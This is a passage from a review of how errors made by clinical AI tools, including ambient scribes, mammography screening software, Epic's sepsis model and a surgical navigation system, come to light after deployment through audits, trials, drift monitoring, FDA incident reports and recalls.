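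None of these audits included clinicians' own notes on the same visits, so none shows that AI scribes write worse notes than clinicians. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration compared the two using recordings of five simulated primary care visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored them without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

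Some of the recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes did especially badly with noise and masks. Scores also depend on organisation and usefulness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a note contains false statements. Raters don't always agree. Fox and colleagues cite an older study of 220 emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

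The clinicians in this comparison worked from a recording and knew that writing the note was the task, so ordinary notes are probably less careful. For their companion paper on AI checkers, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections against the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, and the average number of such differences per note was about 7 in one collection and 11 in the other. An auditor who uses a clinician's note as the reference standard will therefore blame the scribe for some of the clinician's mistakes. The audit used a different standard from the panel's, so we can't conclude from these figures that clinicians do worse than scribes.

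### An examination over the telephone

In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, a patient with a rash calls the doctor. The doctor says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. The scribe's draft still contains a physical examination section describing the rash.

A doctor who checks whether each statement in this draft is true may well approve it, because the patient did describe a rash. The error is the examination heading, which presents the patient's description as something the doctor saw. Most clinic notes have an examination section, so the heading doesn't look odd, especially if the doctor has seen other patients in person that day. To catch the error, the doctor has to ask how they know about the rash, which they can easily answer by remembering that the consultation took place by telephone.

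The next doctor to read the note has less information. If the rash looks different a week later, they may conclude that it has changed, when no clinician had seen it before. Fox and colleagues found invented examinations of this kind in notes from ten consultations, written by two of the three scribes. They can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations were remote.

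Sometimes an invented finding is absurd enough to attract attention. One AI scribe listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the doctor's measurements, and recorded it as 13.7°C. If it had written 37.7°C, the entry would still have been wrong about who took the temperature, but probably nobody would have noticed.

### An interpreter's mistake

An AI scribe can also copy an error that an interpreter made during the visit. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenes between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or parent, with 20 mistakes planted in the interpreter's lines. Three medical students acted out the scenes, and the researchers played the recordings to two scribes. One copied 11 of the mistakes into its notes (55%) and the other copied 12 (60%).

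In one scene, a parent says that a boy has no fever but coughs at night and wheezes when he breathes. The interpreter leaves out the wheezing, and one scribe's note mentions only the cough. A clinician who speaks no Spanish has also heard only about the cough, so the note matches what they remember. Replaying the recording wouldn't help unless a Spanish speaker listened too. The clinician might still hear the wheeze through a stethoscope, but neither the note nor their memory gives them a particular reason to listen for it.

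The other scribe evidently used the original Spanish, because its note mentions wheezing at night. This correct statement looks like a hallucination to the clinician, since nobody mentioned wheezing in English. A clinician who checks every sentence against memory might delete it.

The scribes copied almost all of the interpreters' mistakes in relaying what patients said (8 and 10 out of 10) but few of those in relaying what clinicians said (3 and 2 out of 10). Even when a note correctly records what the clinician said, though, the patient may have heard something else, and the note won't show it. In another scene, the clinician tells a patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter says every four. Both notes give six hours, so the researchers counted no copied error. With the usual 500 mg tablets, a patient who followed the interpreter's instructions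 would take 6 grams a day, well over the usual adult limit of 4 grams.

In a third scene, the clinician asks about bright red blood or black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asks only about the red blood, and the patient says no. Both notes record that the patient denied black stools, although the patient never heard that question. The researchers counted this as a copied error. If they had classified such cases differently, the rates would have been 45% and 55%.

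The test was small and used scripted mistakes and August 2025 software. It also doesn't show that scribes are worse than typing notes by hand, since a clinician typing the note would have recorded the same wrong information and would not have recovered the wheezing.

### What edits reveal about checking

Hospitals can't easily observe whether clinicians check their drafts, but they can count how many words change before the final note. At Davis, the vendor supplied this figure for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

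Much of this variation seems to reflect how clinicians like to write. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classes 84.5% of clinicians as moderate editors and 13.5% as heavy editors. The heavy editors probably restructured whole drafts, and they removed about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate editors.

Edits often concern important content. In the 200 notes that Guo and colleagues analyzed, 40% of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, and 27% involved medicines. But many edits don't correct errors. A neurosurgeon interviewed by Guo and colleagues described adding the number of weeks of physical therapy a patient had completed, because insurers want to see it before they approve an operation. Oncologists added details about consent for billing. Edits also introduced hedging more often than they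 removed it, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026). A clinician can make any of these changes without reading the rest of the note.

In the Davis data, about 85% of the notes had edits, but physicians reported problems in only 32% of the drafts they rated. If the two samples were similar, at least half of all drafts had edits but no error that the physician had noticed.

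An unedited note doesn't prove neglect, because the physician may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The share of words changed is also a poor measure of how much a correction matters. Deleting a false diagnosis of diabetes from a 200-word note changes less than 1% of it, while turning the paragraphs into bullet points can change most of it. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for trends in unedited notes as a sign that physicians have become less vigilant, but a rise could also mean that the vendor has improved the scribe.

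The kind of edit is slightly more informative. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 notes. They added a median of 50 words to drafts that were typically 168 words long, and deleted a median of zero, so they removed nothing from at least half of the notes. Doctors can fix an omission by adding text, but they have to delete or replace a hallucination. Either these drafts contained few hallucinations or the doctors missed them, and we can't tell which from word counts.

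The time spent on a draft could also suggest how carefully a clinician checked it. The emergency department study estimates that reading all the drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per note. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. A clinician can read a note in 45 seconds, but that leaves little time to think back over the consultation.

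The delay before signing matters too, but none of the audits above measured it. The 3.9 hours at Davis is the time until physicians rated a draft, and they may have signed the note earlier or later. Researchers tend to treat the delay as a question of efficiency. Pearlman's (2025) study of a scribe, for example, included the time clinicians took to close an encounter, alongside the length and number of appointments.

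Review can remove many errors under the right conditions. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made with speech recognition. But that software mainly transcribes speech, so a wrongly transcribed word often makes the sentence look strange. Errors are less likely to stand out this way in an AI scribe's fluent text.

### After the clinician signs

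Once the clinician has signed the note, only later readers can find the remaining errors. The audits above did not follow notes that far, so they don't show how many errors colleagues, billing staff or patients find. Guo and colleagues say that later readers struggle to spot wrong details in a plausible note, but they did not test this. We can still work out what each reader could compare the note with.

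A colleague can compare an AI-written note with the older chart and with what they find when they see the patient. That would expose a wrong dose if the medication list is right, or a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's if somebody asks about it. It would rarely expose an omission, because a colleague who wasn't at the consultation doesn't know what the patient said.

A coder, who turns the note into billing codes, mainly checks whether it contains what the insurer requires, and an invented examination makes the note look more complete. A coder might catch the invented examination in the telephone example if the billing record lists the visit as a call, but would have no reason to question one after an in-person visit.

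Patients are better placed than either to notice errors, because they were at the visit. They know whether anyone examined them, which medicines they take and whether they are allergic to aspirin. But they have to read the note and understand it. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that "black stool" in a draft should read "patient denies melena", which uses the medical term for black stool. The patient whom the interpreter never asked about black stools would be unlikely to recognize that sentence as an error.

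Errors also become harder to recognise when clinicians reuse old text. Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes in hospital records. If a doctor copies a false allergy from last month's note into today's, a reader who checks the earlier note will find the same allergy listed there.

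## How errors of diagnostic tools surface after deployment

A wrong diagnosis is easier to detect than a wrong sentence in a signed note. The disease eventually appears or it doesn't, whereas little in ordinary care would reveal the error in the note. How long detection takes depends mostly on whether the tool raised a false alarm or missed a disease.

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer. (These numbers are invented too.) It flags 50 of the 60, along with 250 people who don't have cancer.

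| | People | What happens next | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, cancer | 50 | More imaging and a biopsy | No error |
| Flagged, no cancer | 250 | More imaging, sometimes a biopsy | Within weeks |
| Not flagged, cancer | 10 | Nothing | After months or years |
| Not flagged, no cancer | 9,690 | Nothing | No error |

The 10 people with missed cancers go home with a normal result, like the 9,690 in the last row, so nobody has a reason to investigate any of them. A miss is discovered when the person feels a lump, has a scan for some other reason or returns for the next screening round.

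If the hospital audits the program after two months, it may use the records of the 300 people it investigated. The program had flagged all 50 cancers in those records, so the hospital finds no misses and calculates a sensitivity of 100%. The true sensitivity is 50 out of 60, or 83%, because the program missed 10 cancers in people who were not investigated. Statisticians call this verification bias. It is easy to overlook because the same audit gives the right number of false alarms.

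A hospital's estimate of a diagnostic program's sensitivity falls as missed cases surface. If the program catches 50 of 60 cases and 4 of the 10 misses surface within a year, the hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 50 out of 54, or 93%. The estimate will reach 83%, or 50 out of 60, only when the last miss has surfaced. The program seems to get worse although it hasn't changed. A new version installed in the meantime would look better than the old one simply because its misses have had less time to surface.

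An audit can slightly overcount false alarms if it takes place soon after the follow-up tests, because those tests sometimes miss a cancer that was correctly flagged. In the Dutch breast screening programme, some women with cancer were recalled for further tests and still got an all-clear. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* attributes most of these delayed diagnoses to radiologists who misread or misclassified the abnormality during the further tests, and a smaller share to biopsy errors.

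### Missed cancers at Johns Hopkins

Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed up 24,427 screening mammograms from Johns Hopkins, where radiologists could see the Transpara program's marks and scores. The radiologists recalled 187 women who turned out to have cancer. Another 18 women got a normal result but were diagnosed with cancer within a year, after a median of 239 days. Eight of these cancers were found as lumps, nine on the extra MRI scans that some high-risk women have, and one on a chest CT.

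Half of the known misses surfaced because the woman was having MRI scans anyway. For an average-risk woman with the same tumour, the all-clear would have counted as correct, at least until the tumour grew. The researchers also relied on their own institution's records, which may not include women diagnosed elsewhere.

The researchers checked whether the program had marked each cancer, so we can work out how many of its misses the radiologists caught:

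| | Radiologist recalled the woman | Radiologist missed the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Program marked the cancer (175) | 172 | 3 |
| Program did not mark it (30) | 15 | 15 |

The radiologists found 98% of the marked cancers and 50% of the unmarked ones. These rates come from everyday work, without the artificial mix of cases in the experiments. The true rate for unmarked cancers is probably below 50%, because the table leaves out cancers that nobody found within a year.

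The gap between 98% and 50% doesn't prove automation bias, because cancers that the program fails to mark are probably also harder for people to see, and some of those that MRI revealed may have been invisible on the mammogram. An earlier analysis by the same group found no significant change in the cancer detection rate after the program was introduced.

The result also depends on whether the program must mark the cancer's location to be credited with detecting it. The program gave an intermediate or elevated score to 10 of the 18 examinations that the radiologists had read as normal, but in 7 of those it marked the wrong part of the breast. Scoring by examination counts all 10 as successes, yet a radiologist who correctly dismissed one of those 7 marks would still have missed the cancer. Across all 205 cancers, the program's sensitivity was about 92% by examination score but 85% by location.

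### What interval cancers measure

Screening programmes count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish MASAI trial, calls them "a very good measure" of how effective a screening method is. Researchers use them partly because counting deaths from breast cancer takes much longer.

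The trial's percentages appeared earlier. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the numbers of women behind them:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

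*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a 12% lower interval cancer rate with AI, a difference of 11 women. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial mainly aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 compared with 89), but the researchers present this comparison as descriptive only. The trial used one AI program and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

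Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group has 65 more known ones. Luck may explain part of the difference. The rest are presumably still undetected in the standard group and will surface at a later screening round or, if they grow slowly enough, not at all. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, double reading found 62% of them, not 74%. The AI group must have undetected cancers too, so its 80.5% detection rate is probably also too high.

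In the Dutch study, about 27% of the women with breast cancer had a delayed diagnosis. In 62% of the delayed cases, radiologists had missed the cancer at one screening round and found it at the next. A count of interval cancers leaves out these cases because it includes only cancers found between rounds.

Many interval cancers aren't misses, because the tumour grew after the screening or left no visible sign on the images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined 46 interval cancers and classed 8 as clear misses and another 10 as showing small but significant signs. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists judged 37 of 119 Swiss cases potentially missed. In the British cohort of *A comparison of tumour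 characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, the share was 12.9%, compared with about 20% reported for the national programme. Some of this variation probably comes from the reviewers, since a faint shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows that a cancer appeared there.

Interval cancers are better for comparing two ways of screening than for counting one program's misses. In a randomised trial, both groups should have about the same number of fast-growing tumours, so these don't distort the comparison.

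Trials are also slow. The women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, but the interval cancer results came out in January 2026, by which time a hospital might be using a newer version of the software. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger trial in England, EDITH, will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in early December that recruitment had begun. British women are screened every three years, so the last to join may not be due for their next mammogram until about 2032.

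### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, mentioned earlier, was in use for years before outside researchers showed how much it missed. It took that long even though sepsis develops within hours or days, so one might expect errors in predicting it to surface quickly.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, using what staff have entered in the patient's record. Each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. Epic's internal documentation put the model's AUC at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

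The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is or where the hospital sets its alert threshold, so it doesn't show how many alerts will be false.

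*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model at Michigan. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, or 1,709 hospital stays. Its score reached the alert threshold in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have been most useful.

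Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

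This also helps explain why staff at the bedside were poorly placed to notice the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
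| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could push the score up. A nurse checking a patient with known sepsis would usually have seen a high score that agreed with what the team already thought. The model's scores from before anyone had acted ranked patients no better than chance.

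The misses were even harder to notice. When a doctor recognises sepsis unaided and starts treatment, nobody has a reason to check whether an alert should have come first. A false alarm can look like a success if the patient gets antibiotics and never develops sepsis, because the treatment may seem to have prevented it.

Michigan may have been a difficult setting for the Epic sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

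Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Counting only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the update had mostly fixed the old version's worst flaw.

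False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Hospitals have also been slow to switch to the new version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used the old one.

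Even this evaluation can't count every miss. Under its definition, a patient has sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is counted as not having it. An alert can also appear correct because of the response to it, since a doctor who takes a culture and gives antibiotics makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. The researchers found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

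### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Michigan's nurses noticed that the old version had one problem, too many alerts, and reported it in the spring of 2020, a year before the validation came out. The hospital switched the alerts off that April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived.

Alert counts supported the nurses. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared two weeks, one three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and one three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

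The study did not measure accuracy, so this doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many people with severe COVID-19 may have needed urgent attention whatever the cause. But the hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis, and the alerts took up nurses' time when they had little to spare. People complained within weeks because the excess alerts interrupted their work, which missing alerts don't do.

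### Looking for drift

Drift is a change in a tool's accuracy after deployment. *Recognising Errors in Radiology AI Implementation* lists several causes, including software updates, changing patient populations, new diseases and variation between users.

Drift towards false alarms is much easier to notice than drift towards misses. Suppose the hospital in the screening example examines its 10,000 people over a year, so it investigates about five false alarms a week. If a new scanner doubles that number, the staff will probably notice within a month or two. If the program instead starts to miss 20 cancers a year rather than 10, that adds only about one miss every five weeks, and each may take months or years to surface. The number of cancers found would drop from 50 to 40, but chance often moves a yearly count of 50 by 7 or more, so one year's drop would be weak evidence that the program had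 become less accurate.

Instead of waiting for new errors to surface, a hospital can keep a test set of old cases with known outcomes and rerun the program on them after every software update. Because the outcomes are known, the hospital can have results within days. The old and new versions read the same images, so chance has much less effect on the comparison. But old images don't reflect later changes in the hospital's patients or scanners, so the hospital needs to add new cases as their outcomes become known.

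A second radiologist can also reread a sample of current all-clears. In the screening example, a random sample of 500 of the 9,700 all-clears would contain half a miss on average and would probably contain none. Rereading the examinations that scored just below the threshold should find more misses for the same effort, but it would no longer give the miss rate for all-clears overall.

Counting disagreements between clinicians and the tool requires no follow-up, but it fails if clinicians defer to the tool, as participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment often did. Counting alerts avoids this problem. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the researchers recommend investigating sudden rises in alert volume.

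Little is known about how well monitoring works in practice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring but contained little evidence from tools in routine use. The reviews also offered no settled standard for how bad a result has to be before a hospital acts on it.

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, checked the second version of the sepsis model before showing its scores to anyone, so the scores could not have influenced who got antibiotics. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 hospital visits and calculated its accuracy every week. They found no drift between mid-March and the end of August 2024, a period that didn't include a winter flu season.

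The result of the silent test depended on the definition of sepsis. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three common definitions, which counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. A hospital that changed definitions between two checks could mistake the difference for drift. The test also suggested that the new version's performance still depends partly on clinicians' actions. Under the definition that Epic had used to train it, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers included only scores from before clinicians first ordered a lactate test, a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis.

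Follow-up of mammograms at Johns Hopkins found a fault in the program that was probably there from the start. Among healthy women, the program rated 2.7% of those who had never had breast surgery or a biopsy clip (a small metal marker left in the breast) as elevated risk, but about 6% of those who had. Among women with an elevated rating, 81 of the 595 without that history had cancer, compared with 17 of the 327 with it. Ten radiologists read those 327 examinations over seven months, or about 33 each. Each radiologist would have seen one or two cancers among them, instead of the four or five expected at the other group's rate. Few people would notice that difference while reading thousands of mammograms.

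The hospital had introduced the program in March 2024, and the results came out in October 2026. Most of the delay came from following the women long enough to know who had cancer, but counting the elevated ratings would have given an early warning. The program rated more than 6% of examinations in the surgery and clip groups as elevated, compared with 3.1% of other examinations. At the hospital's pace of screening, that difference would have been clear within about a month, although the count would not have shown whether it came from false alarms or from more cancer.

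## What incident reports and surveys show

The follow-up at Johns Hopkins searched a full list of patients for errors. An incident reporting system, by contrast, records a problem only after somebody has noticed it and suspects a device.

The main American collection of such reports is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database on medical devices. The agency receives over two million reports a year of suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to its *MDR Data Files*. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE by the end of May. AEMS is meant to publish reports faster and make them easier to search.

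### How a report reaches the regulator

The duty to report depends on who noticed the problem and how badly it ended. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main rules:

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tell the FDA within 30 days | Tell the FDA within 30 days | Tell the FDA within 30 days if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone |
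| Hospital or outpatient facility | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tell the manufacturer within 10 working days | No duty |

Physicians' offices don't count as facilities, so hospitals' reporting duties don't apply to them. Individual clinicians and patients may report problems voluntarily. The rules also cover only medical devices. American vendors generally sell ambient scribes as documentation software, so a false allergy in a drafted note would not normally belong in MAUDE.

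The deadlines start when the hospital or company "becomes aware" of the event. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines this as the moment an employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has happened. If no employee has such information, no deadline starts.

When a mammography program and a radiologist both miss a cancer, the woman may find a lump ten months later. Before the miss can reach MAUDE, somebody has to open the old images, check what the program displayed, decide that it may have contributed to a serious injury, and tell the manufacturer. The doctors treating her don't need to do any of this. They might also conclude that the program didn't malfunction, since even a program that is working properly misses some cancers.

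If the radiologist had found the cancer despite the program, nobody would have been hurt and the hospital would have had no duty to report. MAUDE therefore probably lacks both the errors clinicians never notice and many of those they catch in time.

People also fail to report device problems that they could have recognised. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons, including not connecting an event with a device, not knowing how to report it, and a culture of not reporting. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* explains that facilities also sometimes report an injury before they know whether a device contributed to it, so many MAUDE reports list devices that were merely present.

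### The first count

The first systematic count of reports about machine-learning devices covered January 2015 to October 2021 and included 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and the other 14 were voluntary. Manufacturers often hear of problems from customers, so these figures don't show who noticed the problems first.

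Of the 266 events, 218 (82%) involved problems getting data into the device rather than wrong answers. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266. Scanner arms moved by themselves, compression plates came loose and machines froze in the middle of a scan. Unlike a wrong diagnosis, such faults are obvious to everybody in the room.

Only 25 events came mainly from an algorithm error, such as a wrong heart rhythm, bladder volume or insulin dose. That count covers all machine-learning devices in the national database over almost seven years, while the follow-up at Johns Hopkins alone found 30 cancers that one program had failed to mark. The devices were less widely used during the database's seven years, but the difference is too large to treat the count as a measure of how often they are wrong.

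Mistakes in using a device contributed to 18 events, 10 of which (56%) harmed a patient, compared with 13% of the events caused by device problems. This doesn't prove that misuse is more dangerous, because people may report device problems whether or not anyone is hurt, but report their own mistakes only when someone is.

In 11 events (4%), a user caught the problem before it could do harm, for example by recognising that a calculated dose of insulin or radiation was too high. An experienced user knows roughly what such a dose should be, so a large error stands out. We can't treat the 4% as a catch rate, because we don't know how many wrong outputs users saw, including those they corrected without reporting and those they followed without realising they were wrong.

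### A reassuring result after a heart attack

One of the 25 algorithm errors shows how a false negative can be discovered. After a patient had a heart attack involving two coronary arteries, software used a CT scan to estimate how much each artery restricted blood flow. The result is a ratio where 1 means no restriction, and doctors usually consider 0.80 or below a sign of trouble. The software gave 0.83 for one artery and 0.92 for the other, so neither seemed to need treatment.

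A second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74. The patient had further tests and an emergency procedure to open the blocked vessel.

A normal result looks odd in a patient who has just had a heart attack in the same arteries, which may be why somebody repeated the analysis. In a patient with vague chest pain, 0.83 would have seemed believable. The case also shows why one rerun can reveal more than studying the original number, since nothing about 0.83 suggested that the true value might be below 0.50. The report didn't establish whether the first result had affected the patient's care.

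A device can give false reassurance even when it works as designed. Five people used a consumer heart monitor while having heart attacks, and it displayed a normal rhythm. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error because the monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms and can't detect heart attacks. At least one of the five delayed going to hospital because of the result.

### Whether the reports contain enough detail

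Babic and colleagues examined a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Many lacked the basic facts needed to investigate an AI error, and all four of the facts below were missing more often than in reports about medical devices in general:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
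| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Location and date matter in incident reports about software because without them nobody can see where and when failures cluster. If a program fails on images from a new scanner, for example, the reports should cluster at the hospitals that bought the scanner, starting in the month they installed it.

The categories are also unreliable. MAUDE classed two of the 943 events as deaths, both of people who used a blood glucose meter. In one case the caller later said that the death was unrelated to the meter, and in the other nothing indicated that the meter was involved. Many events classed as malfunctions turned out to be mistakes by a technician or user, such as testing blood with an expired strip.

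A system for identifying bacteria accounted for 319 of the reports, the glucose meter for 275 and the heart flow analysis for 101. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that products with many reports are bad, since their makers may be conscientious about reporting. Another possible reason for the high counts is that these three products are easier to check than most diagnostic tools, because users can quickly get a second measurement. A laboratory can retest the bacteria, a patient can prick another finger, and a cardiologist can measure the pressure in the artery with a wire.

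Report totals can be misleading. In an invented example, program A gives 1,000 wrong outputs in a year and its users notice 2% of them, while program B gives 100 and its users notice 50%. If users report half of what they notice, program A gets 10 reports and program B gets 25. Program B looks worse in the database even though it has a tenth of the errors and much better oversight. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, compare devices or track changes over time.

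Finding the relevant reports is laborious. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several countries' databases. The researchers had to screen many entries by hand because the naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI. They tried to automate the work with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

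### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because the manufacturer or regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries.

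A search of both sources by product and manufacturer name found no matching entry for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Searching by name probably missed some entries, but the result still suggests that many faults are found in some other way, perhaps through the company's own testing, and that a hospital can't rely on published reports for an early warning.

Ren and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls. Sources described usage problems for 12 of the recalled devices, nearly the same number as had software problems (11) or wrong or unexpected output (10). The analysis also recorded only whether a problem had ever come up, not whether it came up before the recall. Devices with a reported usage problem had an estimated 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the data were compatible with anything from no increase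 to almost 11 times the risk.

Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Software-only devices may fail less often because they have no mechanical parts to jam or cables to fray, but the same gap would appear if they failed just as often and people noticed fewer of the failures.

An earlier count found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. So people do notice wrong outputs and sometimes act on them, but the count doesn't include how many patients had received a wrong output by then.

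### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. The company Acclarent added machine learning to it in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the reports the FDA had received before and after this change.

In the system's three or so years on the market without AI, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly four years with AI, there were at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. In one case, the patient's lawyer told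 a judge that the surgeon's own records showed no awareness of being near the artery. Reuters could not see those records, and Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury.

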